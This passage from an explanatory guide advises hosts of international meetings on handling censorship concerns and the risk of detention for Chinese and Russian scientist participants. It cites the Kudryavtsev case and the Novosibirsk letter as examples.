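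If hosts describe every Chinese scientist as a neutral expert and never mention censorship, their audience may think the scientists are free to criticise the government. Hosts can explain in general terms that some participants speak under restrictions, without guessing what any of them privately believes. They can also let other people raise subjects such as surveillance or political prisoners, so that a Chinese guest does not have to choose between defending the government and condemning it. The discussion will then be less complete, because the people with the most direct experience may say nothing.

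Hosts need to agree in advance what they will do if a participant gets into trouble. Publicity has sometimes helped. According to T-invariant, Russian authorities released the physicist Viktor Kudryavtsev from detention during their treason investigation after a broad public campaign. But the open letter from Novosibirsk did not prevent the later convictions, and a foreign campaign could make matters worse for someone who still hopes to settle a dispute quietly. The host should therefore ask each participant privately, before the meeting, whom to contact and whether to speak out. Some will prefer silence, and the public may then never learn that they lost their freedom to travel because of a meeting.
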